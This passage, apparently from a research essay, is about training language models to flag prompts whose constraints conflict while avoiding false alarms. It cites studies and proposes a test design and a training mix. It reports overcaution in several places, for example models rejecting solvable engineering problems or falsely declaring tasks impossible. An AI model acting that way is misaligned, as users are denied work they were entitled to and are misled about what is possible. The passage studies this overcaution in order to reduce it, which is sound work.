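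At a 2% conflict rate, GPT-4o would ask about 20 needless questions for every conflict it caught. If each took 30 seconds to answer, users would spend 10 minutes on needless questions per conflict caught. A draft with a note that mistakenly flags a conflict would waste less time, although the model might have broken a constraint it could have met.

### Checking before writing

Newer models raise far fewer false alarms when checking is a separate step. *Solving versus Verifying* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) tested six models on 91 sound tax cases and 108 with a contradiction, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately. When asked to calculate the tax, the four most accurate models declined to answer at most 15% of the contradictory cases. In a separate call, all six models only had to label the facts as sound, incomplete or contradictory. Across the six models, this call caught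 77% of the contradictions and wrongly reported a contradiction in 2.5% of the sound cases.

With those rates and a 2% conflict rate, 39% of flags would be correct. This result depends on having separate labels for contradictory and incomplete cases, because the models also called 80% of the sound cases incomplete, often with good reason, since the descriptions left out details such as the taxpayer's age. If the system had stopped at any complaint, it would have rejected more than four-fifths of the sound cases. A model trained on conflicts likewise needs to distinguish prompts whose constraints cannot all be met from prompts that merely leave out details it would like to have.

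*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate apps by tapping and typing. Some instructions contradicted themselves, such as one to press delete to save a file. Prompting the agents to check feasibility before acting raised GPT-5's rate of correctly stopping on these from 4% to 51%, while its success on feasible tasks stayed at 76%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of correctly stopping rose from 31% to 59%, and its success on feasible tasks fell by about two points. These figures suggest few new false alarms but don't measure them directly, because an agent's success rate doesn't change when it needlessly stops on a task it would have failed anyway.

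The best results come from engineering. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) gave models designs for steel beams and spinning disks whose loads or speeds were a known amount above or below the point of failure. When Claude Opus 5 had to give a full set of answers, it accepted 21 of 40 impossible designs. When asked only whether the load or speed could be reached, it rejected all 40 impossible designs and none of the 40 possible ones.

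That question specified which quantity to check. The equivalent for the product notice would be "Can five sentences of at least 12 words fit into 50 words?", which reveals most of the problem. A user's prompt with ten constraints doesn't indicate which three to compare. The sample is also small. Even with no false alarms in 40 designs, the true rate could be as high as 7%. At that rate, if 2% of prompts had conflicting constraints, only about a fifth of flags would be right.

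Checking the flags would also help. If the model lists the conflicting constraints and shows its arithmetic in each flag, a program or a second model call can test the claim. Suppose this check confirms 90% of correct flags and 5% of false ones. GPT-4o's recall would fall from 96% to 86%, but its false alarm rate would fall from 40% to 2%, and 47% of the remaining flags would be correct. The check would run only on prompts the model had already flagged.

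### Tight but feasible prompts

False alarms are most likely on prompts that leave little room. For the product notice, the number of possible sentence lengths depends on the word limit L. Five sentences of 12 words use 60 words, and the writer can distribute any words left over. For limits of 60 or more, the number of different length patterns is:

patterns = C(L − 55, 5)

C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five items from n. A limit of 60 words allows one pattern of sentence lengths, 61 allows six, 65 allows 252 and 70 allows 3,003. The notice is therefore still hard to write when the limit is several words above the minimum of 60. A model that hits an exact sentence length 80% of the time would succeed at the 60-word version about a third of the time (0.8⁵).

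A model rewarded for flagging impossible prompts may also learn to flag prompts that are merely hard, because it can fail every attempt at either kind. Vasileva found that 12 of 15 models fully satisfied fewer than half of the prompts once there were three constraints, and that five attempts let a model handle only one or two more constraints. At the 5.7% success rate for eight constraints, 16 attempts in a row would all fail 39% of the time. When they all fail, an all-or-nothing reward gives the same scores as on an impossible prompt.

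Two models in the engineering tests often rejected problems that could be solved. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026), an earlier study of 30 problem pairs, found that gpt-oss-120b rejected 14 of the possible problems and only 10 of the impossible ones, each time citing only the difficulty of calculating by hand. In the later study, GPT-6-Luna solved 6 of 38 possible designs and rejected 18. In a follow-up with new disks, it rejected at least half of the possible ones whenever it had to give full answers. Its reasons were difficulty, a supposed lack of a unique solution, or a limit it had calculated wrongly. But when Yang and Wang asked only whether the speed could be reached, it raised no false alarms and caught 14 of 20 impossible disks.

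Some of these rejections may have been honest, because the only alternative to "solved" was "cannot solve", whether the problem was impossible or just too hard for the model. Conflict training should therefore also let the model admit that it missed a constraint without calling the task impossible, as suggested earlier. For the 60-word notice, a weak model could then write "My third sentence has only 11 words; I couldn't fit the warranty terms into 12." That is more useful than a false claim of impossibility, because the user knows that another attempt might work.

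Harsh penalties for wrong answers can cause false alarms. Yang and Wang told models that a correct answer would earn one point, a wrong one would lose nine and "cannot solve" would score zero. Claude Opus 4.8 went from rejecting 5 of 18 impossible disk problems to rejecting all of them, with no false alarms. But Claude Haiku 5.5, which had raised no false alarms before, rejected 16 of 20 solvable beam problems. Because the same penalty affected the two models differently, a developer has to tune it for each model, as with any reward threshold for flagging.

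### A test for over-flagging

A suitable test would have four parts:

1. **Pairs.** At least 300 conflicting prompts, each with its feasible twin. The values should lie at several distances from the boundary, such as word limits of 40, 55 and 59 on one side and 60, 65 and 80 on the other.
2. **Unseen types.** At least 100 more pairs whose type of conflict never appeared in training. If training covered lengths, these could cover banned letters or clashing layouts.
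3. **Position and number.** Versions of the same pairs with 4, 8 and 12 constraints, and with the conflicting ones together or apart, at the beginning, middle or end.
4. **Ordinary prompts.** About 5,000 requests sampled from real use, with conflicts at whatever rate they occur.

A developer needs many ordinary prompts because the false alarm rate has to be so low. If a model raises no false alarms on n prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. The 100 sound prompts used by He and colleagues could therefore never show a rate below 2%. With 4,900 sound prompts and a true rate of 1%, a developer would see about 49 false alarms and could place the rate between roughly 0.7% and 1.3%. People should read every flag, along with a random sample of the prompts the model didn't flag, to estimate how many conflicts it missed.

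The pairs also need the check for surface cues described earlier. In the 30 pairs from their earlier study, Yang and Wang found that the stated load or speed alone separated possible from impossible problems almost perfectly (AUROC 0.94 to 1.00). They built the later problems so that this number didn't help to tell the two apart, and the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance level.

The results need several measures, because a model can do well on one and badly on the others:

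| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Recall | Share of conflicting prompts that the model flags |
| False alarm rate | Share of satisfiable prompts that it flags, with twins and ordinary prompts reported separately |
| Correct naming | Share of conflicting prompts on which the flag names every constraint in the minimal conflicting set and no others |
| Partial answer | Constraints that the draft meets, divided by the most that any response could meet, plus a reader's rating of the writing |
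| Truth of claims | Share of the model's compliance claims that are true, and share of all responses that contain a false one |
| Joint success | Share of pairs in which the model correctly names the conflict and also meets every constraint of the twin |

Other tests already use some of these measures. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests whether models refuse when a supplied text can't support an answer, reports false refusals, missed refusals and the accuracy of the stated reason. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *VCIFBench*, gave ten models 100 impossible instructions about videos. In 30 of these, the conflict arose only when three constraints were combined. Only 60 of the 1,000 responses reported a conflict, and 54 of those identified every constraint involved. A response that listed all the constraints in the prompt would apparently also count as identifying every one involved, so the table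 also requires that the flag name no constraints outside the conflict.

If a model only asks a question, there is no draft to score. The tester can reply "Please write your best version" and score the result. Without this step, a model could raise its average score by drafting only when the task was easy.

Joint success is the hardest measure to game, since a model that flags everything scores zero, as does one that flags nothing. Yang and Wang used a version of it when they changed how models could report a problem. They replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. The table shows the three models that completed all 30 pairs:

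| Model | Impossible version rejected | Possible version solved | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 → 30 | 28 → 30 | 12 → 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 → 30 | 24 → 19 | 8 → 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 → 30 | 29 → 25 | 26 → 25 |

After the change, all three models rejected every impossible problem. However, joint success fell slightly for Sonnet 5.5, which had little room to improve, and Opus 4.8 improved but solved five fewer solvable problems. Only two of those five failures could have been false alarms, because the model attempted the other three problems and got them wrong.

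### How much of the training data should conflict?

The share of conflicts in training affects how readily a model suspects one. If m is that share and the model learns to judge probabilities correctly for its training data, its odds need adjusting for real use:

odds in use = odds in training × [π / (1 − π)] / [m / (1 − m)]

Suppose half the training prompts contain conflicts and the model is 90% sure that a new prompt does too. If only 2% of real prompts contain conflicts, the true probability is 16%. The same 90% confidence would correspond to a true probability of 39% if 22% of the training prompts had conflicts, and 78% if 5% did. The adjustment matters much less when the model has checked the constraints with arithmetic. If it is 99.9% sure after training on the half-conflict set, the true probability is still 95%. A developer can therefore reduce false alarms by adding ordinary prompts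 to the training set or by teaching the model to prove a conflict before flagging it.

The most direct evidence on how many unanswerable questions to include in training comes from banking. *FinRAG-12B* (2026) describes a model that answers questions from supplied documents and should decline when they don't contain the answer. Its developers varied the share of unanswerable questions in the training data from 10% to 30%, in steps of two percentage points. A share of 22% gave the best balance. With too few, the model made up answers, and above 26% it increasingly declined questions it could have answered.

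That range is narrow, and the best value for text constraints may be quite different. The studies of missing facts and ambiguous requests described earlier used shares of 30% and 75%. Larger shares of unanswerable problems also lowered accuracy in mathematics training. None of these experiments paired conflicting text constraints with feasible twins. Such pairing should allow a larger share of conflicts before the model starts over-flagging.

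Huang and colleagues showed how much it matters that a model objects selectively. They found a direction in the model's internal state that made agents stop, and added it only when a separate signal indicated a likely conflict. They calibrated that signal on pairs of feasible and conflicting instructions. Qwen3-VL-8B succeeded on 71% of feasible tasks with this method, but on only 46% when they added the direction on every input. For another agent, UI-TARS, the success rate fell from 77% to 29%. They steered the models rather than training them, but training on many examples of flagging and no matching feasible prompts could also make a model object indiscriminately.

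The wording of the flags may also matter. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of false refusals in safety training, found that most refusals in an existing dataset open with a stock phrase and then give a reason. If every flag in a conflict dataset began with "I notice a conflict", a model could learn to open that way for any long list of constraints and then invent a reason. Starting with the calculation avoids this. A model that first writes "5 × 12 = 60, and your limit is 60" has worked out that the notice is possible before committing to an objection.

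A reasonable first mix of 10,000 prompts would be 500 conflicts, 1,000 twins and 8,500 ordinary requests. Each conflict would have two twins, one with a limit that can only just be met and one with more room. The developer could then train versions of the model on mixes with 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% conflicts, keeping two twins for each conflict. They could rule out any version whose false alarm rate on ordinary prompts reaches the limit calculated from real use, and choose the one with the highest joint success from the rest.
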